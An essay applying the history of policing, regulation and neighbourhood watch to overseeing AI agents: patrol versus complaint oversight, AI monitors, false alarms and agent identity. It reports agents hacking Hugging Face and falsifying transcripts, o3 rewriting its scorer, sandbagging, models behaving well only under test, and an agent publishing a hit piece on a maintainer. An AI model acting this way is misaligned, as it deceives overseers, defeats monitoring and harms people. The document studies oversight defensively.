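# Policing, Regulation and Neighbourhood Watch as Models for Governing AI

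## What police, regulators and neighbours do, and how AI governance borrows from them

Police forces, regulatory agencies and neighbourhood watch schemes help a society enforce its rules. Police detect offences, mostly committed by individuals, and bring offenders before a court. Regulators set the conditions under which firms may operate and send inspectors to check whether they comply. A neighbourhood watch has almost no power of its own. Its members watch one another's homes and tell the police what they see.

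People who design oversight for artificial intelligence have borrowed from police, regulators and neighbours, often with AI agents in mind. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, to pursue a goal someone has given it. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) raises the idea of AI systems built to police other AI agents. In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (2024), the law and economics professor Gillian Hadfield argues that AI agents should carry identification and register, much as companies do. Three researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) call for a "social contract" of behavioural norms between AI agents, which is closer to the norms neighbours share than to police work.

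Whether these borrowings work depends on what the original institutions needed to succeed. Their history is a fair guide to those needs, because lawmakers usually created them after an earlier arrangement had failed, and sometimes wrote down why.

### Police

Medieval England had no professional police. *The Statute of Winchester*, which Edward I issued in 1285, required residents to do the policing. Six men kept watch at every city gate, twelve in each borough and four or six in each town, from sunset to sunrise through the summer months. They could hold any passing stranger until morning. If the stranger resisted, the watch raised the hue and cry, a shouted alarm that brought out the whole town and then the towns nearby, until somebody caught the fugitive.

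The statute opens with a complaint that jurors who had sworn to name offenders kept quiet, because many of the offenders were local men and the victims were often strangers. In response, Edward made the whole hundred, a subdivision of a county, liable for any robbery committed there. Residents had forty days to pay for the loss or hand over the robbers.

London still relied on local night watches in the early nineteenth century. According to the preamble to the *Metropolitan Police Act 1829*, many watchmen were unfit for the job, there were too few of them, their authority covered too small an area, and the separate watches did not co-operate. Parliament replaced the watches with one force under a secretary of state. Richard Mayne, one of the force's first two heads, wrote its "Primary Objects", which put preventing crime ahead of detecting and punishing offenders.

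A longer list of nine principles is usually attributed to the politician Robert Peel. The Peel Web's *Sir Robert Peel's Nine Points of policing* reports a search that found no evidence that Peel wrote them, and the UK government's *Definition of policing by consent* (2012) agrees. Two of the nine are relevant to AI. One is that the more the public co-operates, the less force the police need. The other is that police should leave it to the courts to judge guilt and punish.

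### Regulators

"Regulation" is a loose word, and Koop and Lodge (2015), in *What is regulation?*, tried to pin it down by reading the most-cited articles on the subject in six social science disciplines, twenty from each. Few of the articles offered a definition. Most of them shared a picture of the typical case all the same: a public body deliberately sets binding standards for the economic activity of private firms, monitors the firms, and sanctions those that fall short. (A sanction is a cost that the enforcer imposes on a violator after the violation.)

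Regulation also differs from most criminal law because it aims to change how firms do something the community values, such as running cotton mills, rather than to stop an activity such as burglary. Most proposals for governing AI companies are regulation in this sense. A proposal to outlaw some class of AI system is closer to criminal law and needs a different kind of enforcement.

Britain's early factory laws show what inspection adds to a rule. An 1831 Act limited the working day to twelve hours for everyone under 18 but had no enforcement procedure, according to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*. The 1833 Act barred children under nine from most textile mills and capped the week at 48 hours for those aged nine to thirteen. Employers also had to hold an age certificate for each child, according to The National Archives' *1833 Factory Act*, so inspectors had a document to check.

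The Act created four inspectors, who could enter any factory and impose penalties. EBSCO's *Factory Act* emphasises that the national government appointed them so that local interests would have less influence over them. But the four inspectors had about 4,000 mills to cover, and owners widely evaded the law. Enforcement tightened only as the century went on.

### Neighbourhood watch

The modern neighbourhood watch began in the United States in the 1970s. The National Sheriffs' Association's *National Neighborhood Watch Program Manual* (1979) traces it to 1972, when sheriffs and police chiefs asked for help against rising burglary and vandalism, especially in rural and suburban areas. Seattle launched a well-known project in 1973, and a British version followed in Cheshire in 1982. According to surveys cited in *Does Neighborhood Watch Reduce Crime?* (Holloway, Bennett and Farrington, 2008),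 by 2000 41 percent of Americans lived in communities with a scheme, and 27 percent of households in England and Wales belonged to one.

In a typical American scheme, a block captain answers to a coordinator, who deals with the local police. Holloway and colleagues set out several ways such schemes might reduce crime. Reports from residents may lead to arrests. Burglars who know that residents are watching may expect to get caught and stay away, which is why schemes put up street signs. Neighbours can also make an empty house look occupied by mowing the lawn or clearing away newspapers. People who know one another may also keep better order on their street.

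NIJ Journal's *What is Neighborhood Watch?* (2009) describes the residents as the "eyes and ears" of law enforcement. They do not enforce the law themselves, so a report is worth little unless somebody with authority acts on it. Axios' *The neighborhood watch gives way to AI surveillance* (2026) describes doorbell cameras and phone apps replacing block captains and porch meetings.

### Companies and AI agents

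People who say that AI needs a police force or a regulator may want it to oversee companies or AI agents. The companies include developers, which train AI models, and many operators, the people and organisations that put AI agents to work. Companies and agents differ enough that a sound argument about one can fail for the other.

A company is a legal person, so it can sue and be sued in its own name. Its assets can go towards fines and damages, and a court can order it to do something or stop it from trading. Hadfield points out that to start a company, the founders must register a unique name, an address and someone whom others can sue. Its managers also have salaries and careers to lose.

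On 16 November 2026 the State of California filed *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, after alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models and agents. The main allegation, as summarised in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), is that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. California sued an organisation rather than the AI agents, and it is hard to see what it could have gained by suing the agents.

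An AI agent has no such legal standing. It has no property that a court could take and no managers it could summon. AI agents are also hard to count, because many copies of one model can run at the same time. Hadfield concedes that a registry would have to decide what counts as a single AI agent when software can vanish and reappear, but thinks the law could set a rule, as it does when it requires every business to have its own name.

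A law can close the gap by requiring a named person or business to answer for each AI agent, or by giving AI agents a legal status of their own, with assets from which to pay damages. Hadfield thinks separate legal status may become necessary once AI agents are very numerous. Blycha and colleagues build on the first approach, with a registry that ties every AI system to at least one identified legal person.

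A person named as responsible for an AI agent may still not be liable, because courts mostly hold people liable for harm they should have foreseen. Hadfield predicted that operators would often escape liability on this ground, since nobody can say in advance what an AI agent will do. Blycha and colleagues answer that liability depends on whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, so an AI agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. That reply looks strong for familiar harms such as fraud or a data breach, but it is weaker for kinds of harm nobody has seen before.

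### The principal–delegate problem

A driver hears a noise and takes the car to a garage. The mechanic looks underneath and says the brakes need replacing. The driver cannot tell whether this is true, and the mechanic earns more from new brakes than from saying the car is fine.

The driver is the principal, the person on whose behalf someone acts, and the mechanic is the delegate, the one who acts. (Economists call the delegate "the agent" and speak of the principal–agent problem, but that term is easily confused with AI agents.) The problem arises when the two have different interests and the delegate knows or does things that the principal cannot see. If either condition is missing, the problem mostly goes away. A driver who is also a mechanic can check the brakes, and a mechanic who is the driver's sister probably doesn't want to cheat.

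The driver can get a second opinion, ideally from someone who will not be doing the repair. The driver can also ask to see the worn parts, or choose a garage that depends on its reputation. All of these take time or money, and a second mechanic is another delegate whose honesty the driver has to take on trust.

Edward I, as principal, had the same problem with his jurors, the delegates who knew who the robbers were. He could not watch every village more closely himself, so he introduced a penalty for staying silent. Under the new law people would name offenders, in the statute's words, "for fear of the pain more than for fear of any oath".

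Governing AI involves a chain of delegation. Voters delegate to a legislature, which delegates to a regulator, which relies on a developer's staff to report honestly on their own models. An operator hands a task to an AI agent, which may hand parts of it to other agents. Any link can fail on its own. The regulator may come to serve the industry it regulates, a failure known as capture. An AI agent that does exactly what its operator wants can still harm the public if the operator wants to commit fraud.

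### How to test an analogy

One can test a comparison between institutions by asking what made the original work and whether the new case has it too. If someone proposes a night watch of AI monitors, the fact that they patrol or never sleep shows only that the name fits. The 1829 preamble can serve as a checklist for the proposal: whether the monitors are fit for the task, whether there are enough of them, how far their authority runs and whether they share what they find.

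Human institutions work partly because of things no lawmaker put there. People often keep rules even when they face no penalty for breaking them. *Institutional AI* (2026) attributes this to moral commitment, emotion and concern for reputation, and concludes that its own scheme for governing AI agents must rely only on explicit, verifiable mechanisms. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, adds that human institutions often rely on lasting identities and reciprocity, which are unreliable when an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure a participant.

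Törnberg therefore treats theories of human institutions as a starting point and proposes experiments in which matched populations of AI agents work under different rules. Such experiments are easier with AI agents than with human societies. Nobody could test the effect of the hue and cry, for example, by rerunning thirteenth-century England without it.

Words borrowed from human behaviour also need care. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents as "negotiating" or "colluding". They use these words for a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and make no claim about intent. This convention is sensible because it lets designers use the vocabulary of policing without assuming that AI agents think like human criminals.

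The history of policing, regulation and neighbourhood watch suggests six conditions for successful enforcement. Each needs to be checked separately for companies and AI agents, because a company may meet a condition that an AI agent does not.

1. Violations can be seen. The factory inspectors had a right of entry and a certificate to ask for. Enforcers can inspect as a matter of routine (patrol oversight) or wait for those affected to complain (alarm oversight), but under either method a violation has to leave some trace that a watcher can read.

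2. The violator can be identified. In 1285 a stranger could lodge on the edge of a town only if a host would answer for him. Where nobody could or would name the robber, the hundred paid. Liability for a group is thus a fallback for cases where identification fails, and a law that makes operators answer for their AI agents works in a similar way.

3. The violator responds to sanctions. Deterrence, which means preventing violations through the expectation of a sanction, does nothing to a violator that is indifferent to the penalty. Prevention in the strict sense, making the violation impossible or harder to commit, escapes this condition. Edward's statute also ordered landowners to clear the undergrowth for two hundred feet on each side of the main roads, so that robbers had nowhere to lurk. A cleared verge hinders even a robber who has no fear of punishment.

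4. The watchers are independent of the watched. The jurors of 1285 were not, and Parliament had the same worry in mind when it made factory inspectors national appointments. Watchers also need some independence from one another. If several AI monitors run on the same underlying model, they may all miss the same thing, which is called correlated failure.

5. The enforcers together are stronger than the violator. The hue and cry relied on numbers, and the statute required every man between fifteen and sixty to keep arms according to his wealth, from knives and bows up to a horse, a lance and a coat of mail. Four inspectors facing 4,000 mills had the law behind them and were still too weak. With AI agents, much depends on where they operate. Reid and colleagues observe that an organisation can control the whole of a system in which it runs every AI agent, that it loses this reach in an environment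 it shares with other organisations, and that on the open internet no central authority governs at all.

6. The enforcers can themselves be checked. Under the statute constables reported failures to the king's justices, including those of sheriffs and bailiffs who did not join the pursuit, and the justices reported to the king at every parliament. The reports stopped there. The statute named nobody to inspect the king, and anyone who builds a scheme of this kind has to decide who will stand at the top of it and what will keep that person or body honest.

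## Choosing between routine inspection and complaints

An overseer can detect violations through routine inspections ("patrols") or complaints ("alarms"), and has to decide how far to rely on each. Most of the theory about this choice comes from political scientists who studied how the United States Congress controls federal agencies. Congress is the principal, and the agencies are its delegates, which know far more about their own work than any member of Congress does.

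### Why legislators prefer alarms

Congress put little effort into inspecting agencies, and scholars used to take this as a sign that it had lost control of them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that Congress was relying on a different kind of oversight. They called inspections "police patrols" and the other kind "fire alarms". On patrol, a committee reads an agency's documents, commissions scientific studies, observes work in the field and holds hearings. To set up an alarm, Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information, the right to challenge the agency in court, and help organising themselves.

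Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides, lays the argument out as three assumptions and their consequences. With the reasons that McCubbins gives in *Abdication or Delegation?* filled in, it goes like this:

1. Congress can oversee an agency by patrol or by alarm. A patrol uses up members' own time, while an alarm leaves most of the watching, and its cost, to citizens and interest groups.
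2. Members want to win re-election, so they look for credit and avoid blame.
3. Agencies act as delegates of Congress, which can refuse them money or overturn their decisions.
4. A patrol may turn up a violation that no voter minds, and a member gains nothing by correcting it. An alarm comes from someone who does mind, and who will notice when a member puts things right.
5. Members therefore get more out of alarms than out of patrols, at less cost.
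6. Because alarms pay, members will respond to them. Agencies expect this and try not to set them off, so Congress can control them while appearing to do very little.

If oversight relies on complaints, somebody still has to set up the procedures that prompt them. McCubbins points to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires an agency to announce that it is considering an issue, invite comments, and connect its decision to the evidence. A group that dislikes where the agency is heading therefore finds out early and has a record to complain about. Without rules like these, the people affected may learn of a decision only when it is too late to change it.

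Step 3 is open to doubt. Magazinnik's slides cite the political scientist Rachel Potter, who objects that agencies respond to the procedures Congress imposes and can use them to their own advantage. McCubbins concedes that an agency that pleases the president or one chamber may be safe from the rest, because overturning its decision usually takes a new law.

Scholars also disagree about how much patrolling Congress does and whether it matters. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) report that committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, often after an interest group has raised an alarm. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight significantly affects what agencies do. Brookings' *A Congressional Oversight Office* warns that Congress has largely given up routine patrols as the parties have polarised, and risks losing power to the executive.

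The bigger limitation for anyone borrowing the argument is that it explains what suits *legislators*. According to step 4, a violation that no voter notices is not worth a member's time. An AI regulator whose job is to prevent harm would still want to find that violation, so it has a reason to patrol that a member of Congress lacks.

### When an alarm is worth believing

A complaint is useful only if the overseer has some reason to believe it. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) used a simple game to work out what those reasons could be.

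An agency proposes to replace an existing policy. The legislature does not know whether the new policy is closer to what it wants. A complainant knows, and tells the legislature that the proposal is either better or worse than the existing policy. The complainant may be lying. With probability *v*, an outside source reveals the truth, and a complainant who lied incurs a penalty *t*. The legislature can also spend resources to investigate for itself, which is the patrol option, before it accepts or rejects the proposal.

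The expected penalty for a lie is *t* × *v*. If the penalty is 100 and the truth comes out one time in ten, the expected penalty is 10. A complainant who would gain 5 by misleading the legislature has no reason to try, but one who would gain 50 will lie. The legislature can therefore rule out only lies told for small gains, and a penalty that keeps people honest about a minor nuisance may not deter them from lying when a competitor's whole business is at stake.

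Lupia and McCubbins find four conditions that help the legislature learn from an alarm:

- The complainant faces a penalty for lying.
- Somebody who knows the facts has taken an action that cost them something. An agency that spends a lot on a proposal, for example, is probably not proposing a trivial change.
- The complainant wants the same outcome as the legislature.
- The legislature may be able to verify the complaint.

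Except in extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient for the legislature to learn from an alarm. If all four are missing, it learns nothing from the alarm, and if patrols are also too expensive, delegating power means giving up control over it. The paper's most practical advice is to encourage competition between complainants with opposing interests, since each will want to expose the other's lies.

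AI changes two of these conditions, in opposite directions. A written complaint used to take its author an hour or so, which was weak evidence that the author cared. An AI system can now write thousands of plausible complaints with almost no human effort, so a complaint is very little evidence that anyone cares. But complaints about AI agents should be easier to verify than most. If the operator has kept a log of what the agent did, an investigator can compare the complaint with the log.

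### Biased complainants and harms without a victim

Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, doubts that complainants will often share the legislature's preferences. They are people who gain or lose from a regulation, and they usually hold more extreme views than legislators, who have to answer to both sides. Bawn adds that legislators generally know this, and that Congress is seldom in doubt about what the Sierra Club or the National Coal Association wants from air quality rules. Knowing the bias makes it easier to allow for, but without shared preferences the legislature has to rely on penalties, costly actions or verification.

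An overseer can also receive too many alarms. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes research on appeal courts, where a dissenting judge can alert the Supreme Court to a bad decision. A judge with extreme views may dissent over deviations the Supreme Court would rather let pass. If this happens often enough, the Court starts to ignore the dissents, including those it would have wanted to act on.

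A more serious problem is that nobody complains about some errors, a point Cameron and Gordon take from the economist Canice Prendergast. Students complain when a teaching assistant gives them an unfairly low grade, but not when the grade is unfairly high. Likewise, people complain when an agency wrongly refuses them a benefit, but not when it wrongly grants one. Officials who want to avoid complaints will therefore learn to approve claims. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* similarly concludes that political oversight of regulators leads to biased and inconsistent decisions when it relies on simple, easily obtained signals and the thing being regulated is complicated.

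Like the unfairly high grade, many of the harms that worry people about AI agents give nobody an immediate reason to complain. An agent that cheats on a programming task may hand over software that appears to work, which pleases its operator. An agent that deliberately does badly on a safety test, which researchers call sandbagging, harms nobody at the time. Other harms have victims, but the victims may not know that an AI agent was responsible, or may each lose too little to bother complaining. If the harm is a catastrophe, a complaint comes too late to help. A hotline for AI agents to report one another would produce complaints in some of these cases, but finding the rest requires routine inspection.

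### What it costs to patrol with AI

McCubbins and Schwartz could assume that patrols were expensive, because a committee cannot follow every official and record what each one does. But an operator can record nearly everything an AI agent does, and a second AI system can read the record. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, leading AI companies already do this with the agents they use for their own work. A monitoring model reads transcripts of the agents' actions and flags suspicious ones for human reviewers, who decide what to do about them. The monitor reads a transcript only after the agent has acted, so it can expose sabotage but cannot stop it.

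The largest public example of such reading came after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done. They describe the work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts alone contain as much text as about 10,000 novels, which would take a person 27 years to read at a novel a day.

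The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI gave them, or around $300 per transcript. This overstates the cost of routine monitoring, because the transcripts were very long and the credits also paid for experiments and for analysing the messages. Even so, careful reading is expensive enough that most overseers will have to choose which AI agent runs get it.

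An obvious way for an overseer to choose which runs to read is at random. Suppose it reads 1 percent of runs and recognises every violation in them. An agent that offends in one run has a 99 percent chance of escaping detection. An agent that offends in 50 runs escapes only if the overseer misses all 50, which has a probability of 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. The overseer therefore has about a 39 percent chance of catching it at least once. That chance reaches 90 percent only when the agent offends in 230 runs.

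Random checks are thus better at finding habits than single acts. They suit AI agents better than people in one respect, because if 50 copies of the same model each misbehave once, an overseer who catches one of them learns something about all 50. But a 1 percent chance of noticing a single catastrophic act afterwards is of little use.

### How well AI reads AI

The METR investigators reported several errors by the AI agents they used for analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The model they mostly used, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this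 was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the agent that submitted the code had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

The investigators also could not rule out that their AI readers had lied to them, since copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. Even so, they say they could not have done a similar investigation without AI in the time they had.

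Lupia and McCubbins' four conditions are also useful here. In their game, a patrol is reliable because the legislature looks for itself. An overseer who sends an AI system to look is again relying on a report from a better-informed source. The AI gives up nothing by flagging a transcript, nobody knows whether a penalty would matter to it, and its preferences are uncertain. The remaining condition is verification, which in practice means checking some of the AI's work against the judgement of people who have read the same transcripts.

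METR had already collected the material for such a check. *MALT* (2025) contains transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks, which people have reviewed and labelled. Some of the agents sandbagged or reward hacked, the latter meaning that they cheated to get a good score instead of doing the task. Others behaved properly and serve as a comparison. METR built the collection because it had started to use AI monitors and had no way to tell whether they worked.

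In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, the political scientists Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's tests in October 2026 with two of the original models (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They also added a second dataset of risky actions that AI agents had taken for real users. Each model read transcripts and judged whether the agent had misbehaved, and Hall and Thompson compared these judgments with the human labels.

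How much a reader catches depends on how readily it flags transcripts. Hall and Thompson report results at the setting where a reader wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent transcripts. At that setting, the best readers caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80 percent of the sandbagging. Every reader caught one of the easier cases, in which OpenAI's o3 model, asked to build a system for solving a programming problem, rewrote the function that scored its work so that it always passed, and explained this in its reasoning.

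The sandbagging figure needs some caution, because in most of those cases somebody had told the agent to sabotage its task and then edited the instruction out of the transcript. An agent that sandbagged without being told to might leave fewer signs, or different ones. Two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to assess the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have solved this, but they kept METR's wording so that they could compare results.

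They conclude that AI readers are very useful for estimating how common a kind of misbehaviour is, but that the models they tested are not good enough when an overseer needs to catch nearly every case. Making a reader miss fewer cases also makes it raise more false alarms.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

An error rate of a few percent is intolerable when violations are rare, because almost everything an inspector looks at is then innocent, and wrongly flagging even a few percent of a very large number of innocent cases produces many false alarms.

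If 1 in 1,000 runs is bad, a million runs include 1,000 bad ones and 999,000 good ones. A reader that catches 95 percent of bad runs flags 950 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2 percent of good runs, it adds 19,980 false alarms. Under 5 percent of the roughly 20,900 flags would be correct. At ten minutes a flag, checking them all would keep two people busy for a year.

| Who reads the million runs | Bad runs flagged | Good runs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
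|---|---|---|---|
| One reader that catches 95% and wrongly flags 2% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| One reader that catches 80% and wrongly flags 5% (about what Hall and Thompson found for sandbagging) | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| Two readers in turn, each catching 95% and wrongly flagging 2%, with unrelated errors | 903 | 400 | 69% |
| The same two readers, making identical errors | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |

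Police forces have this problem with burglar alarms. The blog Grits for Breakfast claims that 98 to 99 percent of these alarms are false and that they make up 10 to 12 percent of most departments' patrol calls. It proposes making alarm companies verify that a crime has happened before the police send anyone.

Overseers of AI can do much the same by having a second reader check the first one's flags. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) used one company's model, Claude Fable, to help write detailed criteria for each kind of misbehaviour, and another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a sceptical verifier of the cases flagged as severe.

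As the table shows, a second reader can reduce the false alarms from about 20,000 to 400, but it also discards about 50 real cases. This works only to the extent that the two readers make different mistakes. Two copies of one model may make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds nothing. Using models from different companies is a sensible precaution, but their errors may still be related because companies train their models on much of the same text.

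People can also concentrate on the most suspicious transcripts instead of checking every flag. In an Anthropic test with three models that the company had set up as saboteurs, the automated auditor was better at picking out transcripts for people to read than at reaching a verdict. It identified only one of the saboteurs by itself, but a human auditor found the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the automated system had scored highest for concerning behaviour.

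The same arithmetic puts a limit on Hall and Thompson's more hopeful conclusion, that AI readers can measure how common misbehaviour is. An overseer who knows a reader's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the reader flags 2.093 percent of runs. Subtracting 2 and dividing by 0.93 gives 0.1 percent, which is the right answer. But if the false-alarm rate is really 2.1 percent and the overseer believes it is 2, the estimate doubles to about 0.2 percent. If 10 percent of runs were bad, the same mistake would only move the estimate from 10 percent to 10.1. AI readers can therefore measure common misbehaviour well, but to measure rare misbehaviour the overseer would need to know the reader's error rates very precisely.

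AI readers thus weaken the 1984 case for relying on complaints, but they do not remove it. Inspection was limited then by the time it took to look for problems, and it is limited now by the time it takes to check what the AI has flagged. Unlike a flag from an AI reader, a complaint from a person at least shows that somebody thought something had gone wrong.

### Systems that recognise a test

Drivers slow down for a speed camera they can see, and many speed up again once they have passed it. The camera measures their speed accurately, but that doesn't show how fast they drive a mile further on. Any inspection has this weakness, because the inspector sees a sample of behaviour and assumes that the rest is similar. The assumption fails if the people being inspected know which behaviour is being sampled.

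In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen's engineers had written software that detected when an emissions test was under way and changed how the car ran until the test was over. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares this with testing frontier AI models, which can sometimes tell that someone is evaluating them. It notes that Volkswagen's engineers had to decide to cheat, whereas training may lead models to do well under test conditions without anybody intending it.

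More testing does not help if an AI agent recognises the tests and behaves well in them. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary runs. If it cannot tell tests from real work, ten thousand tests should turn up about ten violations. If it recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, even ten million tests will turn up none. Worse, the overseer will have what looks like excellent evidence that the agent is safe.

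Inspectors can try to make tests more realistic. Anthropic measured the realism of its audits by having an AI judge compare pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use of its programming tool Claude Code, and pick the more realistic one. The judge would pick the audit half the time if the two were indistinguishable, but it did so only 4.6 percent of the time. Giving the auditing system access to real instructions, tools and code raised the figure to 32.8 percent, though the judge still usually picked the transcript from real use.

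The alternative is to inspect real work, much as police might measure speeds from an unmarked car. If an overseer reads a random sample of logs from ordinary use, there is no separate test for the agent to recognise. An agent that assumes someone might read any of its runs can avoid being caught misbehaving only by behaving well in all of them or by hiding what it does.

Some agents try to hide what they have done. The agents that METR investigated wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and they worked hard to find ways to falsify them. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command, always on a small scale. A log is therefore good evidence only if the agent cannot alter it. Ideally, a separate system that the agent cannot reach would keep the log.

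Complaints come from people who have dealt with the agent in real use, so they may expose an agent that behaves well only in tests. If complaints keep arriving while an overseer's tests find nothing, the overseer has good reason to doubt the tests.

### The privacy objection

Logging everything an AI agent does also means logging a good deal about the people who use it. Someone may have asked the agent to draft a letter to a divorce lawyer, sort medical bills or look for a new job. A police patrol stays mostly on public streets, whereas a complete log also records what people do in private. Logs can be stolen, and the authorities may later use them for other purposes. People who know about the logs may stop asking for help with anything sensitive. Alarm oversight is much less intrusive, because nobody investigates until somebody has complained.

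The usual reply is that recording something is different from having a person read it. An operator can encrypt logs, delete them after a few months, and let people read them only if an AI reader flags something. It can also give different audiences different access. OpenAI let the METR investigators read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but allowed them to publish only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, with others in paraphrase. OpenAI did this to protect its commercial secrets, but the same arrangement could also protect users' privacy.

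This reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on the false-alarm rate. With the reader from the earlier example, people would open the records of nearly 20,000 innocent runs to find 950 bad ones. Adding a second reader whose errors were unrelated to the first one's would reduce that to about 400 innocent ones. Fewer false alarms save reviewers' time and protect users' privacy, so an overseer who wants permission to log everything should first have to show how often its readers are wrong.

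The case for complete logs is also stronger for some AI agents than for others. It is strong for an agent that tests a developer's new model inside the company, because that agent handles few private details, could do a lot of damage, and may make mistakes that have no victim to report them. An agent that helps someone with personal correspondence is in nearly the opposite position, so an operator could keep its log sealed until the user complains or a court orders it opened.

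## Establishing which system acted and who answers for it

When a log or a complaint shows that an AI agent did something wrong, somebody has to work out which agent it was and which person or company should answer for it. Police rarely struggle with the first task once they have a suspect, because people are easy to tell apart and count.

### One body, one person, one record

A burglar has only one body, so someone who was in Leeds at nine o'clock has an alibi for a burglary in London at that time. The burglar whom police arrest in March is the same man who broke into the house in January, and they can ask him what he remembers. If a court convicts him, the conviction stays on his record.

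None of this holds for AI agents. Thousands of instances of one model may have been running at nine o'clock. The instance that did the damage may have existed for ten minutes, and a new instance of the same model has no record of the damage unless somebody saved the details to a file. The developer may have updated the model since then. If a register lists a model as having committed fraud, it is unclear which of the copies now running that entry should apply to.

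*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and a group of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI calls, because something has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The logs contain the name of an agent that nobody admits to running, and the open-source agents no longer exist. It is not obvious how many AI agents took part, let alone which one was to blame.

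Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity links an agent's action to the human behind it. "Thick" identity separates agents from one another by finding stable units that each pursue a consistent set of goals. A victim who wants to sue an operator needs only thin identity. Thick identity matters for penalising or restricting the agent itself, because a penalty applied to the wrong agent will not deter the one that acted.

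A hash, a short code computed from a model's weights, shows which model an agent runs on, but not which agent acted. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes it as only a "partial identifier" because every agent started from the same release has the same hash.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a Python software library. A volunteer maintainer rejected the code. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. Nobody knew who was running the agent. Its operator came forward six days later but stayed anonymous.

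The maintainer tells the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog. The operator had set the agent up to find and fix bugs in scientific software and given it its own accounts. The agent used models from several companies in turn, so no one company could see everything it was doing. When it reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the hit piece or reading it beforehand, but left the agent running for six days after it appeared.

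The agent remembered nothing between sessions except what was in its files. One file described its character as that of a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines first appeared. The agent may therefore have partly written the character that led to the attack.

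Even with the operator's account, the maintainer could only estimate what had happened. He put the odds at 75 percent that the agent had acted without instruction or approval, 20 percent that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5 percent that a human had pretended to be an AI agent. He could see only the public activity logs on GitHub, which hosts the code.

### What each link could have known and prevented

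The chain in this case runs from the developers through the operator to the agent, and could have gone on to sub-agents.

The developers could have known that their models might write such a post if an operator gave them a combative character. The file contained none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training, so a developer could have tested for this with ordinary instructions and trained the model to refuse. But no developer was well placed to foresee this particular attack, because each saw only part of the agent's work.

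The operator knew that the agent could publish without approval, and he or she could have read the character file at any time. Checking each post before publication would have taken a few minutes a day and prevented the attack. Switching the agent off afterwards would at least have prevented another attack.

Just before it published the post, the agent had more information than anyone else involved, since it had both the maintainer's name and the finished text. It could have left the post unpublished. It is much harder to say whether the agent "knew" it was doing harm.

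Nobody has reported a sub-agent in this case. If the agent had created one to collect the maintainer's public writing, the sub-agent might have received a harmless-looking request that didn't reveal its purpose. People can misuse AI agents this way by splitting a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless.

Sometimes no single party in the chain could have prevented the harm, for instance when it arises between the agents of different organisations, a risk Reid and colleagues warn about.

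Lawyers call this the problem of "many hands". *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. This is sensible, but in the Rathbun case the two tests identify different parties. The operator, who could most easily have prevented the attack, is anonymous and may have little money. The developers could afford to pay, but saw only part of what was going on.

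Kolt also relays the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could escape liability by exercising less control, because principals are usually liable for a delegate's wrongs only to the extent that they control the delegate. "You respond, dont ask me" would then be a defence. But principals are also liable for their own negligence in choosing or supervising a delegate, and under that rule the same words count against the operator.

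### What the law of agency offers

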